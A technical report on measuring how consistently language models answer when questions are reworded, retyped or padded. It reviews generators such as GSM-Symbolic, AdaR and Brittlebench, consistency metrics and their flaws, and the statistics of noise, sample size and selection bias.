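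The variation between versions is weak evidence for this. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, whatever numbers the question contains. On a 100-question test, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. Among 50 such tests, the best and worst scores will typically differ by about 18 points. Real questions vary in difficulty, which makes the expected gap smaller, but chance can still explain gaps of 12 or 15 points. These gaps show that the model solves some variants of a question and fails others, as any model with scattered errors would. *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, a tutorial on statistics for testing language models, uses GSM-Symbolic as its case study for analyzing such gaps.

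The drop from originals to variants is a more serious finding. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested it again on 20 of the models, all with publicly available weights. They estimated

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁X + u,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, X is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the particular template. The term u is needed because 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

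Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had deliberately chosen ranges close to those in GSM8K, Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contain larger numbers than the originals. They measure this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written as digits in a question, which roughly counts the digits. The original hobby problem scores log 157 + log 23 + log 41 ≈ 5.17, and the accepted variant scores 5.28. Once they included this measure in the equation, the change was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases. So some of the apparent failure to reason was probably difficulty with longer arithmetic.

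The wording of the prompt also mattered. Every prompt in the test begins with eight solved examples. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the solutions in four other formats, two in plain language and two in Python code, and reran the eight affected models. For five of these models, the change was no longer significant in any of the new formats.

The drop may still be real despite these results. If no model's accuracy had really changed, about one in 20 should have reached significance by chance, but eight did. The models all answered the same questions, however, so they are not 20 independent tests. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of two or three points could go undetected. The reanalysis also doesn't cover the irrelevant sentences, which had caused the largest losses. It does undermine inferring from a drop in accuracy that language models in general can't reason. Even in the 2024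 results, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o.

Later models do well on these problems. Lai and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 91.2% on GSM-Symbolic and 93.3% on GSM8K. A related model without the long reasoning scored 85.5% on GSM-Symbolic and 92.3% on GSM8K. The two tests don't contain matching questions, so the differences between their scores can't measure the effect of new numbers alone.

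### Automatic templates in AdaR

Writing templates by hand is slow, so Lai and colleagues automated it to produce training data. They gave the language model Qwen2.5-72B a question, a worked solution and the gold answer, and had it write a template and a Python program. Translating an existing solution into code is easier than solving the problem from scratch, and the program can be checked immediately against the gold answer.

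The new numbers come from ordinary code, because a language model asked to change them gave too little control over how far they moved. For a variable with original value x₀, the code draws

x = x₀ × (1 + Δ), with Δ uniform between −α% and +α%,

and requires that x keep the sign and numeric type of x₀. In the main experiments, α was 500.

This range is asymmetric because a positive number must stay positive. The code can raise the 157 students to as many as 942 but can't lower them below 1, so the average draw is about three times the original. If all three numbers in the hobby problem vary over their full ranges, about 46% of samples give a negative number of hikers. Rejecting those samples raises the average number of students further, from about 470 to about 640. Similar validity conditions may also have contributed to the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic.

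Three checks follow. The first requires the template and the program to use the same variables, and 67.7% of cases pass. The second requires the program to run and reproduce the original gold answer, and 70.7% pass. Each of these checks takes about 3 seconds per 1,000 samples. In the third, a language model solves the new question and must reach the same answer as the program. Here 95.2% pass, but the check takes 612 seconds per 1,000 samples. If a sample fails, the generator draws new numbers, and after 50 failed attempts it discards the question.

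The third check is meant to catch impossible questions, assuming that a model will rarely arrive at the program's answer when the question makes no sense. But the model also receives the program as guidance, so it could apply the formula and get the same answer of −15 hikers. A written condition that a number of people can't be negative would be more reliable and take less computation, though someone has to think of such a condition for each kind of problem.

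Lai and colleagues then trained models by reinforcement learning. The model answers each question several times, and a program rewards the answers that match the gold answer. A model that has memorised a pattern tied to the original numbers should earn few rewards on the variants. The table gives average accuracy over nine sets of maths problems. MetaMATH, a competing method, uses paraphrases and other rewritten questions.

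| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary problems | MetaMATH | AdaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.9 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 37.7 | 46.1 | 45.6 | 48.3 |
| Llama3-8B | 32.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.8 |

AdaR came first with all three models, but its lead varied widely. The 8.5-point gain that the paper highlights is its lead over MetaMATH with Qwen2.5-Math-7B only. With the other two models, the lead was 2.7 and 1.5 points. All three figures measure accuracy rather than consistency.

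Lai and colleagues also compared ways of enlarging the training set for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding variants with new numbers helped more than adding paraphrases, and both helped more than adding new kinds of problem. The method works only where a program can carry out the whole solution and the question has inputs that are easy to change. It would need substantial redesign for proofs and has no obvious use for tasks like summarising a letter.

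### Rewriting with language models

Researchers built controlled rewriters before general chatbots could do this. Polyjuice (2021) is a version of the early language model GPT-2 that takes a sentence and a code for the desired change. Given "It is great for kids" and the code for negation, it can produce "It is not great for kids". Tailor (2022) uses codes for the roles in a sentence, such as who acts and who is acted on, so a user can request a passive version or swap the participants. In both systems, the code specifies a type of change but can't guarantee that the output contains only that change.

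A tester can ask a chatbot to paraphrase a question, but the paraphrases may differ very little from one another. *An Analysis of the Impact of Problem Paraphrasing* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The original question asks how many packs of DVDs you can buy with 104 dollars if each pack costs 26 dollars. Two unrestricted paraphrases both turned the packs into boxes, one of books and the other of toys. The answer is still 4, but the two variants are nearly identical, and neither tests whether the model can handle a different sentence structure.

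An unrestricted rewrite can also make several changes at once. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) argues that treating paraphrase as a single rewrite hides which linguistic changes preserve the meaning. For instance, "financial institute" is a synonym for "bank" where someone deposits money, but not where someone ties up a boat. If a model changes its answer after an unrestricted rewrite, the tester can't tell whether a new word, a new sentence order or a lost detail caused it.

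Han and colleagues define twelve types of paraphrase for maths problems, including reordering sentences, renaming variables and merging sentences. They give the model the name of one type, a description and an example, and tell it to keep the solution logically equivalent. In one question about DVDs, the model moved the price of a pack to the start and the amount of 104 dollars to the end.

The types of paraphrase affect models very differently. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43% of the original algebra problems, 20% when the paraphraser described them through metaphors, and 46% when it broke them into steps. An average over random paraphrases would hide these differences. Keeping the answer the same is also not enough to make a test neutral, because a step-by-step version may include part of the solution.

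GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and then it and a person both judged the same 200 of them. They initially agreed on about 89%. After the researchers improved the judging instructions, the two agreed 94% of the time on whether a paraphrase preserved the logic. That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers measured it on the same 200 examples. If a paraphrase failed, the model tried up to three more times, and if those attempts also failed, a person rewrote it by hand.

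### Constraints on words and on sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) separates changes of vocabulary from changes of sentence structure. Both of its generators use Llama-3.3-70B to write the variants but constrain it in different ways.

The lexical generator prompts a model to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning and any specialist terms. The model must return the new text in one field and a list of substitutions in another, pairing each old word with its replacement. For questions whose answer is a phrase in an accompanying passage, the model must also leave that phrase unchanged.

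With such a list, a person can review the changes quickly, and a program can search the two texts for differences that the model failed to report. But a complete and correctly formatted list can still contain bad synonyms. In one printed example, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The variant changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of his theory, to "Ladder of necessities", and another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". A student who knows the theory well might hesitate over the new options, so a loss of accuracy on such items may partly reflect the missing technical terms.

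The syntactic generator keeps a sentence's words the same, apart from small grammatical adjustments. First, a parser (a program that identifies the subject, object and other parts of a sentence) determines which transformations are possible. For example, a sentence can go from active to passive only if it has a subject and a direct object, the subject isn't "it" and the main verb isn't "have". If several transformations are possible, the generator picks one at random. The language model then receives the sentence, its parts and the chosen transformation, and writes the new version. The model may change only the main clause.

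In the train question from the start of this report, "A train travels at 60 km per hour for 3 hours" has no direct object, so the parser would rule out the passive. "How far does it go?" begins with a question word that isn't the subject, and "does" comes before "it". These two conditions allow the question word to be moved back, which gives "It goes how far?"

In the Maslow example, the generator turned "Abraham Maslow proposed the idea that..." into "The idea that... was proposed by Abraham Maslow" and left all the answer options unchanged. This change is much closer to a pure change of form than the lexical variant is, but it is also smaller. The lexical generator can replace words throughout an item, while the syntactic one rearranges main clauses and makes no change where no transformation fits. Kostić and colleagues control the type of perturbation well but don't match its strength,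 so comparing the two generators can't show by itself that models are more sensitive to vocabulary than to grammar.

### NVIDIA's Data Designer

A generator can also vary the instructions around a problem without changing the problem itself. Nathawani's *Mitigating Prompt Sensitivity* describes how NVIDIA does this with its Data Designer software to produce training data. Each prompt has a general instruction, the problem, and a format instruction that specifies how to write the answer. The generator inserts the problem word for word, so the gold answer is as reliable as it was in the source.

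Ordinary code makes the stylistic choices. It separately draws a sentence type (3 options), a tone (5), a level of strictness (3), a length (3), a subject area (3) and an order for the parts of the prompt (8), which gives 3,240 combinations. The answer format comes from a set of 50 starting examples, made by pairing ten formats with five general instructions. A language model then writes the text to fit these choices.

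For example, a short, strict command with the format at the end might start with "Select the one correct option", then give the problem, and close with "End your response with 'Correct Option: A/B/C/D'". Each format comes with a search pattern that a program can use to find the answer, in this case the letter after "Correct Option:". The model may reword the format instruction as long as the pattern would still match a reply that obeys the new wording.

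Without these separate draws, a language model tends to repeat a few styles. But the draws are only instructions to the model, and some conflict. A prompt can't easily be both "concise" in tone and "detailed" in length, or "strict" in tone and "low" in strictness. Those two pairs alone account for 432 of the 3,240 combinations, or 13%. A typical run of 1,000 prompts also covers at most 0.6% of the 162,000 recipes possible with 50 starting examples. Each tone and each order still appears many times, which may be enough for training.

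Four LLM judges screen the output. Three give yes-or-no verdicts on whether the instruction enforces the format, whether it fits the search pattern and whether the whole prompt is coherent. The fourth grades the general instruction for tone, length and clarity. Nathawani reports that 15–20% of outputs fail at least one of the yes-or-no checks. In the published code, the same model writes and judges the instructions, so it may miss its own typical mistakes.

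NVIDIA's evidence for the benefit comes from internal tests. The company claims that the accuracy of early Nemotron models varied by up to 15 points depending on the wording of the instructions. It also claims that using one standard instruction in 25% of the training examples and varied instructions in the other 75% made the models less sensitive to format without harming their performance on the standard instruction. Outside researchers would need the underlying results to confirm either claim.

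### Choosing a generator

Many of these systems combine methods. In AdaR, a language model writes the template and ordinary code sets the numbers. In the syntactic generator, a parser selects the transformation and a language model applies it. Both use code for the choices the tester wants to control and a language model for the parts that require fluent text. The table compares the three methods when each is used alone.

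| | Seeded rules | Templates and programs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact choice of edit, settings and seed | Exact choice of values and conditions | Type of change only, since the model may make others |
| Naturalness | Good for layout, but typos can look artificial | Fluent but repetitive, sometimes with implausible numbers | Usually the most natural wording |
| Certainty of the gold answer | High for spacing, lower for edits to words | High if the template and program are right, but one error can spoil most variants of a question | Low until someone checks each variant |
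| Cost | Microseconds per variant | High per template, then almost nothing per variant | A model call per variant, plus checking |
| Reproducibility | Identical output from the same version and seed | Identical output from the same template and seed | Requires the stored variants |

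## How consistency is measured across variants

Once a model has answered every variant, the tester summarizes the answers in a few numbers. Measures with similar names can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

For example, a tester might start with four questions that have two answer options each. The tester makes five variants of each question, using the same five perturbations, and runs the model once on each variant.

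| Question | Typo | Layout | Paraphrase | Hint | Persona | Share correct (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | 1.0 |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right | right | 0.8 |
| 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | 0.4 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.0 |

Below, N is the number of questions, M the number of variants per question, and pᵢ the share of question i's variants that the model answers correctly.

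### Accuracy, majority vote and agreement

*Mean accuracy* is the average of these shares:

(1/N) Σ pᵢ = (1 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.55.

Average accuracy depends only on the number of right answers, not on how they are distributed across questions. Eleven right answers out of twenty give 0.55 whether they are concentrated in variants of a few questions or spread over all of them.

*Majority vote* checks only the model's most common answer to each question. Questions 1 and 2 pass, so the score is 0.50. A question that the model gets right three times out of five counts as much as one it gets right every time. The score fairly describes a system that asks five times and takes a vote, but most users ask once.

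*Pairwise agreement* doesn't use the gold answer at all. It is the share of pairs of variants that receive the same answer. If nₒ variants of a question receive answer o, the agreement for that question is

Σₒ nₒ(nₒ − 1) / (M(M − 1)).

For question 2, this gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / 20 = 0.6. The four questions score 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 1, which average to 0.75. Question 4 gets a perfect score because the model gives the same wrong answer five times. Pairwise agreement is the measure here that best matches the definition of consistency at the start of this report.

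A model that guesses between two options agrees with itself half the time, so an agreement score of 0.75 is halfway between guessing and perfect consistency. With four options, guessing gives a score of 0.25. Raw agreement scores from tests with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable.

The flip rate also measures agreement, but only between each variant and the original, so it is sensitive to the model's answer to the original. For question 3, three of the five variants are flips if the model got the original right, and two are if it got the original wrong.

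### Worst-case accuracy

"Worst case" can refer to the worst perturbation or to the worst variant of each question. In the table, the model gets two of the four questions right under every perturbation except the paraphrase, where it gets three, so its accuracy under the worst perturbation is 0.50. But it gets only question 1 right under all five perturbations, so its accuracy on the worst variant of each question is 0.25.

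*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting this strict score together with the mean and the share of questions the model gets right on at least one variant. In the example, these are 0.25, 0.55 and 0.75. The paper calls the last figure latent capability, but it overstates what a model can do on questions with two options, because a model that guesses at random would get 97% of them right at least once in five attempts.

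The strict score also falls as the tester adds variants. In the example, the expected score would be 0.55 with one randomly chosen perturbation, 0.43 with two, 0.35 with three, 0.30 with four and 0.25 with all five. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found the same pattern in real models, whose measured consistency fell steadily as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave nearly the same result, so the decline didn't come from one bad paraphrase. A claim that a model is "right on every variant" therefore means little without the number of variants. Extra variants make mean accuracy and pairwise agreement more precise without systematically lowering them.

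A less extreme alternative is to report a low quantile, such as the accuracy that the model exceeds on 95% of prompt wordings. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of scores over hundreds of wordings with the compute needed to run two to four of them in full.

### Minimum-consistency accuracy and CORE

Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2026), in *CAT*, a toolkit from IBM Research, let the tester choose how strict to be. They define *minimum-consistency accuracy* at a threshold c as the share of questions whose pᵢ is at least c:

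MCA(c) = (number of questions with pᵢ ≥ c) / N.

In the example, MCA(0.8) is 0.50, because questions 1 and 2 pass. MCA(1.0) is 0.25, the strict score from above.

Cavalin and colleagues call pᵢ "response consistency", but it counts correct answers rather than agreement between answers. A low value can mean that the model keeps changing its answer or that it keeps giving the same wrong one, as on Question 4, where response consistency is 0 and pairwise agreement is 1.

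One study tested eight small models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, presenting each question with its answer options in ten different orders. On a set of medical exam questions, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B had a higher mean accuracy than Llama-3-8B-Instruct (65.9% against 56.8%). But Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered more questions correctly in all ten orders (39.0% against 33.2%), so it is the better choice for anyone who needs the answer not to depend on the order.

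Plotting MCA(c) against c gives the toolkit's consistency-accuracy relation curve. In the example, the curve starts at 1 (every question passes when c is 0), drops to 0.75 at c = 0.2 and 0.50 at c = 0.6, and ends at 0.25. A perfect model would have a flat line at 1. The CORE index is the area under the curve multiplied by the curve's similarity to that flat line. The similarity is calculated with dynamic time warping, which stretches two curves to fit each other before measuring the distance between them. Here the area is 0.625, the similarity is 0.55, and CORE is 0.34.

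CORE contains less information than this construction suggests. A question with a pᵢ of 0.8 passes at every threshold from 0 to 0.8, so the exact area under the curve is simply mean accuracy. (The example gives 0.625 instead of 0.55 because the toolkit joins the points with sloping lines.) Stretching a flat line leaves it flat, so the similarity also reduces to mean accuracy if the program uses absolute distances. Writing m for mean accuracy, this gives

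CORE = m × (m + (1 − MCA(1.0)) / 2M).

This formula reproduces the published CORE scores of all eight models to within 0.004 on two of the four benchmarks, but the gaps reach 0.08 on the other two. CORE is thus roughly the square of mean accuracy, with a small correction that is in the wrong direction, since a lower MCA(1.0) raises the index.

Model A, the model in the example, and Model B both get eleven of the twenty variants right, but Model B's correct answers are split 3, 3, 3 and 2 across the four questions.

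| Measure | Model A (5, 4, 2, 0) | Model B (3, 3, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| MCA(0.8) | 0.50 | 0 |
| MCA(1.0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| CORE | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Model B's answers are as inconsistent as five answers to a two-option question can be, yet it scores better on both majority vote and CORE. Pairwise agreement is a better measure of consistency, and reporting mean accuracy alongside it shows whether a model is consistently wrong.

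All these measures depend on judging whether an answer is right or whether two answers are the same, which is easy for lettered options but hard for a paragraph of advice. For open-ended replies, Cavalin and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no check with a similarity score between 0 and 1. They haven't tested this, and any weakness in the similarity score would also affect the consistency measure.

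### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench takes a different approach. Romanou and colleagues score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and ask how much of the variance in these scores comes from the questions and how much from the perturbations:

Total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The first term, the item part, is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second, the prompt part, is large when the model gets the same question right sometimes and wrong other times.

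For Model A, the total is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The prompt part is (0 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0) / 4 = 0.10, which leaves 0.1475 for the item part. The *brittleness score* is the prompt part's share of the total, which is 0.10 / 0.2475, or about 40%, for Model A and 97% for Model B. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up the prompt parts and the totals before dividing, so benchmarks where the model's results vary more get more weight.

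The brittleness score is the prompt part's share of the total variance, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose Model A learns to answer question 4 correctly on all five variants, and nothing else changes. Its mean accuracy rises to 0.80 and the total variance falls to 0.16. The prompt part is still 0.10, so the brittleness score rises from 40% to 62.5%. Comparing two models with different accuracy therefore requires the prompt part as well as the score.

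The split also uses only whether each answer is correct, so a model can switch from one wrong answer to another on a four-option question without increasing the prompt part.

The prompt part also doesn't distinguish a perturbation that lowers scores on every question from perturbations that each lower scores on a few. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a model with separate terms for these. In the example, differences in average score between perturbations account for only 0.01 of the 0.10. The other 0.09 comes from particular combinations of question and perturbation. This kind of weakness is harder to repair because no single wording is bad for all questions, so the tester can't solve the problem by avoiding one wording.

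### Why net accuracy hides flips

Flips in opposite directions cancel out in average accuracy. If perturbing n questions turns b right answers wrong and r wrong answers right, accuracy changes by (r − b) / n, but the share of questions that changed between right and wrong is (r + b) / n.

Tran's unfinished study tests models on school science questions. One perturbation replaces a word with another that people often confuse with it, such as "of" with "off". On every model, the net change in accuracy was close to zero, yet around fifty answers changed. If Tran used all 1,172 questions in the benchmark's usual test set, that is about 4% of them.

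The number of changed answers also determines how much evidence a net change provides. If fifty answers change and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the number that become right will typically differ from the number that become wrong by about seven (the square root of fifty). A net loss of fewer than about 15 answers is therefore compatible with a perturbation that changes many answers but does no harm on average.

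### Separating wording from repeat-run noise

The model answered question 3 correctly on two of five variants, but with only one run per variant, we can't tell whether the wording mattered. The model may always succeed with the typo and the paraphrase and always fail with the other three, or it may have a 40% chance of being right on any run, regardless of wording.

Ten runs per variant can. In the case where wording decides, the five success rates are 100%, 0%, 100%, 0% and 0%. In the case of pure noise, they all lie somewhere around 40%. Romanou and colleagues give the corresponding formula in an appendix, with three parts instead of two:

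Total variance = item part + prompt part + run part.

With R runs per variant, the prompt part is the variance between the success rates of a question's variants, and the run part is the average variance between runs of the same variant. With single runs, the prompt part includes the run part, which is why they call their figure an upper bound. Repeating each variant doesn't remove the noise entirely, because a success rate measured over ten runs is still uncertain. For a question with a true rate of 40%, chance adds about 0.4 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.024 to the variance between variants, which the tester should subtract.

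A model's answers can vary widely even when the prompt stays the same. SciTechDaily reports on a study led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University that asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. The team sent each prompt ten times, and the answers were consistent for only about 73% of the hypotheses. Some hypotheses received five "true" and five "false" answers. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10% to 34% of the variance in output to repeated sampling from the same model.

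*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation from noise and from wording in separate experiments. The first runs a single wording with ten random seeds, and the second runs 30 wordings (three tones times ten personas) at temperature zero. The standard deviation of the answers is the measure of variation in each experiment. If a model refuses so often that fewer than two valid answers remain, the paper records its noise as undefined, because a zero would make the model look perfectly stable. The design needs few runs, but the two experiments use different temperatures, so subtracting the noise figure from the wording figure would be a mistake.

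### How many questions, variants and runs

Recent findings on evaluation noise seem to conflict about the value of repeated runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that repeat-run noise usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs helps a lot. Messing found that repeats were the least useful way to spend a budget.

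They were measuring different things. Messing wanted the accuracy of one model. For one model at a fixed temperature, a simplified version of his formula for the error variance of the average score is

question variance / N + wording variance / M + (question × wording) variance / NM + run variance / NMR.

Extra questions shrink every term except the second, while extra runs shrink only the last term, which is already tiny because it is divided by NMR. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the error variance. Running each prompt three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of adding questions first and then, when they ran out, adding wordings.

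Wang was comparing two models on the same questions. Hard questions are usually hard for both, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The remaining noise comes mostly from variation between repeat runs. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that solve about half of them. For the difference between the models to be statistically significant, it must be 11 points if the comparison ignores pairing, 8 points if it uses pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over runs. However, the main source of noise depends on temperature. On one code-reasoning test, it was variation between repeat runs at temperature 0.8 and differences between questions at 0.2.

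A consistency test resembles Wang's problem more than Messing's. It compares one model's answers to an original question with its answers to the variants, and these are even more alike than two models' answers to the same question. Repeated runs are therefore worthwhile, at least at the temperatures chatbots normally use.

The two kinds of analysis can give very different percentages because they divide up different quantities. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance of single answers to perturbations, while the wording terms in Messing's MMLU analysis account for 2.7% of the error of an average. For Model A's twenty answers, the first method gives a wording share of 40% and the second about 15%. Romanou and colleagues also used harsher changes, including heavy typos. Messing's small figure depends on leaving out a fifth wording, which failed to ask for a letter and so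 led to many cut-off replies. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the share would have been 70%.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) offers a rough guide to how many times to run each prompt. It ran Llama 3.1 8B on each prompt under 20 combinations of seed and temperature, and recorded whether the model refused. A single run matched the majority of the 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts, and the majority of three runs matched it for 95%. The paper recommends at least three runs, and more when the stakes are high. Both percentages are slightly too high because the runs being checked were among the 20 used to determine the majority. They are also averages, and a prompt that the model refuses about half the time would need far more than three runs.

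The number of variants needed depends on the claim. To estimate how often one perturbation changes a model's answer, testing many originals with one variant each is better than testing a few originals with many variants. If the perturbation changes the answer about 5% of the time, around 800 originals give a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. To claim that a particular question is safe under rewording, the tester needs many variants of that question.

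### Variants of one original are not independent

The five variants of each question in the example are not independent, and neither are the 50 variants of each GSM-Symbolic template. If a model doesn't know a fact, it will probably fail on every variant that asks for it. Treating all twenty answers in the example as independent gives a standard error for mean accuracy of √(0.2475 / 20) = 0.11. The standard error rises to 0.22 when each question is treated as one observation, with the scores 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0. By this calculation, the twenty answers give about as precise an estimate as five independent ones.

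The usual remedy is to keep each original question and its variants together in the analysis. For example, the tester can draw original questions at random with replacement, include all the variants of each one drawn, and recompute the measure. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the measure varies. The difficulty term in the GSM-Symbolic reanalysis serves the same purpose. Wang notes that correcting for such clusters can have a large effect, but his own analysis doesn't include a correction.

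The wordings are a sample too, and adding questions doesn't make that sample any larger. Messing demonstrated this with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two chatbot replies. He replaced the voters with one LLM judge and one wording of its instructions, and computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals. With 2,000 comparisons, the intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording. (The "true value" was the average over three judges and five wordings.)

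Many published error bars leave out even more of the variation. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on 89 command-line tasks, and the intervals on its leaderboard reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. Those intervals do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that connect a model to the computer, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

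### The largest drop is too large

Studies often try many perturbations and report the one that did the most damage. This exaggerates the damage, because the perturbation with the largest measured drop is likely to have had bad luck as well as a bad effect. If K perturbations have the same true effect and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the largest drop exceeds the true one on average by

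σ × E[max(Z₁, ..., Z_K)],

where each Z is a standard normal variable. The multiplier is about 0.85 for three perturbations, 1.27 for six and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks towards zero if one perturbation is far worse than the others, since luck then no longer decides which comes last.

Romanou and colleagues report the largest drop within each group of perturbations. Their word-level group contains six perturbations and the other groups three each, so the word-level figure has a larger upward bias. If there were no real effects, noise with a standard deviation of one point would produce a reported drop of about 1.3 points for the word-level group and about 0.8 for the others. They compute confidence intervals by resampling the six benchmarks, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of benchmarks but doesn't remove this bias.

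The same formula describes how a developer can inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before releasing it. Messing simulated this kind of strategy with one LLM judge and one wording in place of the site's voters. Picking the best of 27 equally good versions raised the score by 56 points on the site's rating scale. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the gain to 32 points.

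To get a fairer estimate of the worst case, a tester can split the questions in half, use one half to find the most damaging perturbation, and use the other to measure its effect. This estimate will be less precise, but it won't be inflated by the chance results that made that perturbation look worst in the first half.

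## What the tests have found, and how much of it comes from scoring

Language models usually lose some accuracy even when a perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged. The size of the loss depends on the perturbation and on the scoring program, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is in an unexpected form.

### Brittlebench

Brittlebench (Romanou and colleagues, version dated 23 October 2026) applies 15 perturbations to eight public benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (maths), LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are HumanEval, where the model writes a program, and GSM8K, where it works out a number.

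| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word level | Typos, deleted stop words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | A persona, an emotional phrase, an added explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrasing | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewording |

Eight models took the multiple-choice tests. The table gives each model's average accuracy on the originals, then the points it lost under the most damaging perturbation in each group.

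| Model | Originals (%) | Word level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
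| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Word-level edits hurt every model, while paraphrases made little difference to any model except GPT-5. The two Llama-3.1 models even did slightly better on paraphrased questions. (GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model's wording may be easier for other models to read.)

The word-level edits are harsh, however. The typo generator selects each word with a 50% chance, then alters each character in a selected word with a 50% chance. The edit that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.49 points inserts between one and ten spaces after roughly every tenth character. Few people type like this. Milder edits lowered the same model's score much less, by 1.9 points for merged or split words and 0.19 for spaces around punctuation.

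Ten of the 15 perturbations, from a persona to a space beside each comma, lowered GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points. These edits have little in common, and several barely affected the other models. A shared cause seems more likely than ten separate weaknesses of about the same size, although the paper doesn't identify one. GPT-5's 5.66-point drop on paraphrases is therefore weak evidence that it has a particular problem with them. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.69 to 12.35.

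The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to about 21%, comes from one small model and one perturbation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when five quotation marks surrounded the prompt, a loss of 21.61 percentage points, or about half of its correct answers. When the prompt also included solved examples, the largest loss was 27.34 points, for Qwen3-8B with quotation marks.

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the six open models (those with downloadable weights) on each benchmark, before and after each perturbation. The order changed in 63% of cases. However, a single swap between neighbours counts as a change, and with six models it lowers the rank correlation only from 1 to 0.94. Spaces around punctuation gave an average correlation of 0.91, which is what one or two such swaps would produce. Quotation marks gave 0.67 and line breaks 0.63, and correlations that low require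 bigger moves. With quotation marks, for example, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 62.0%, behind the smaller Qwen3-4B at 68.5%. The paper doesn't report how often the order changes when the same test is run twice, so some of the 63% may be noise between runs.

The damage from perturbations can accumulate. In a case study of Qwen3-8B on MMLU, some pairs of perturbations lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone. The two larger open models tested also declined fairly steadily as the number of typos per prompt rose, while extra spaces and line breaks did little harm however many there were.

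### Reasoning and newer models

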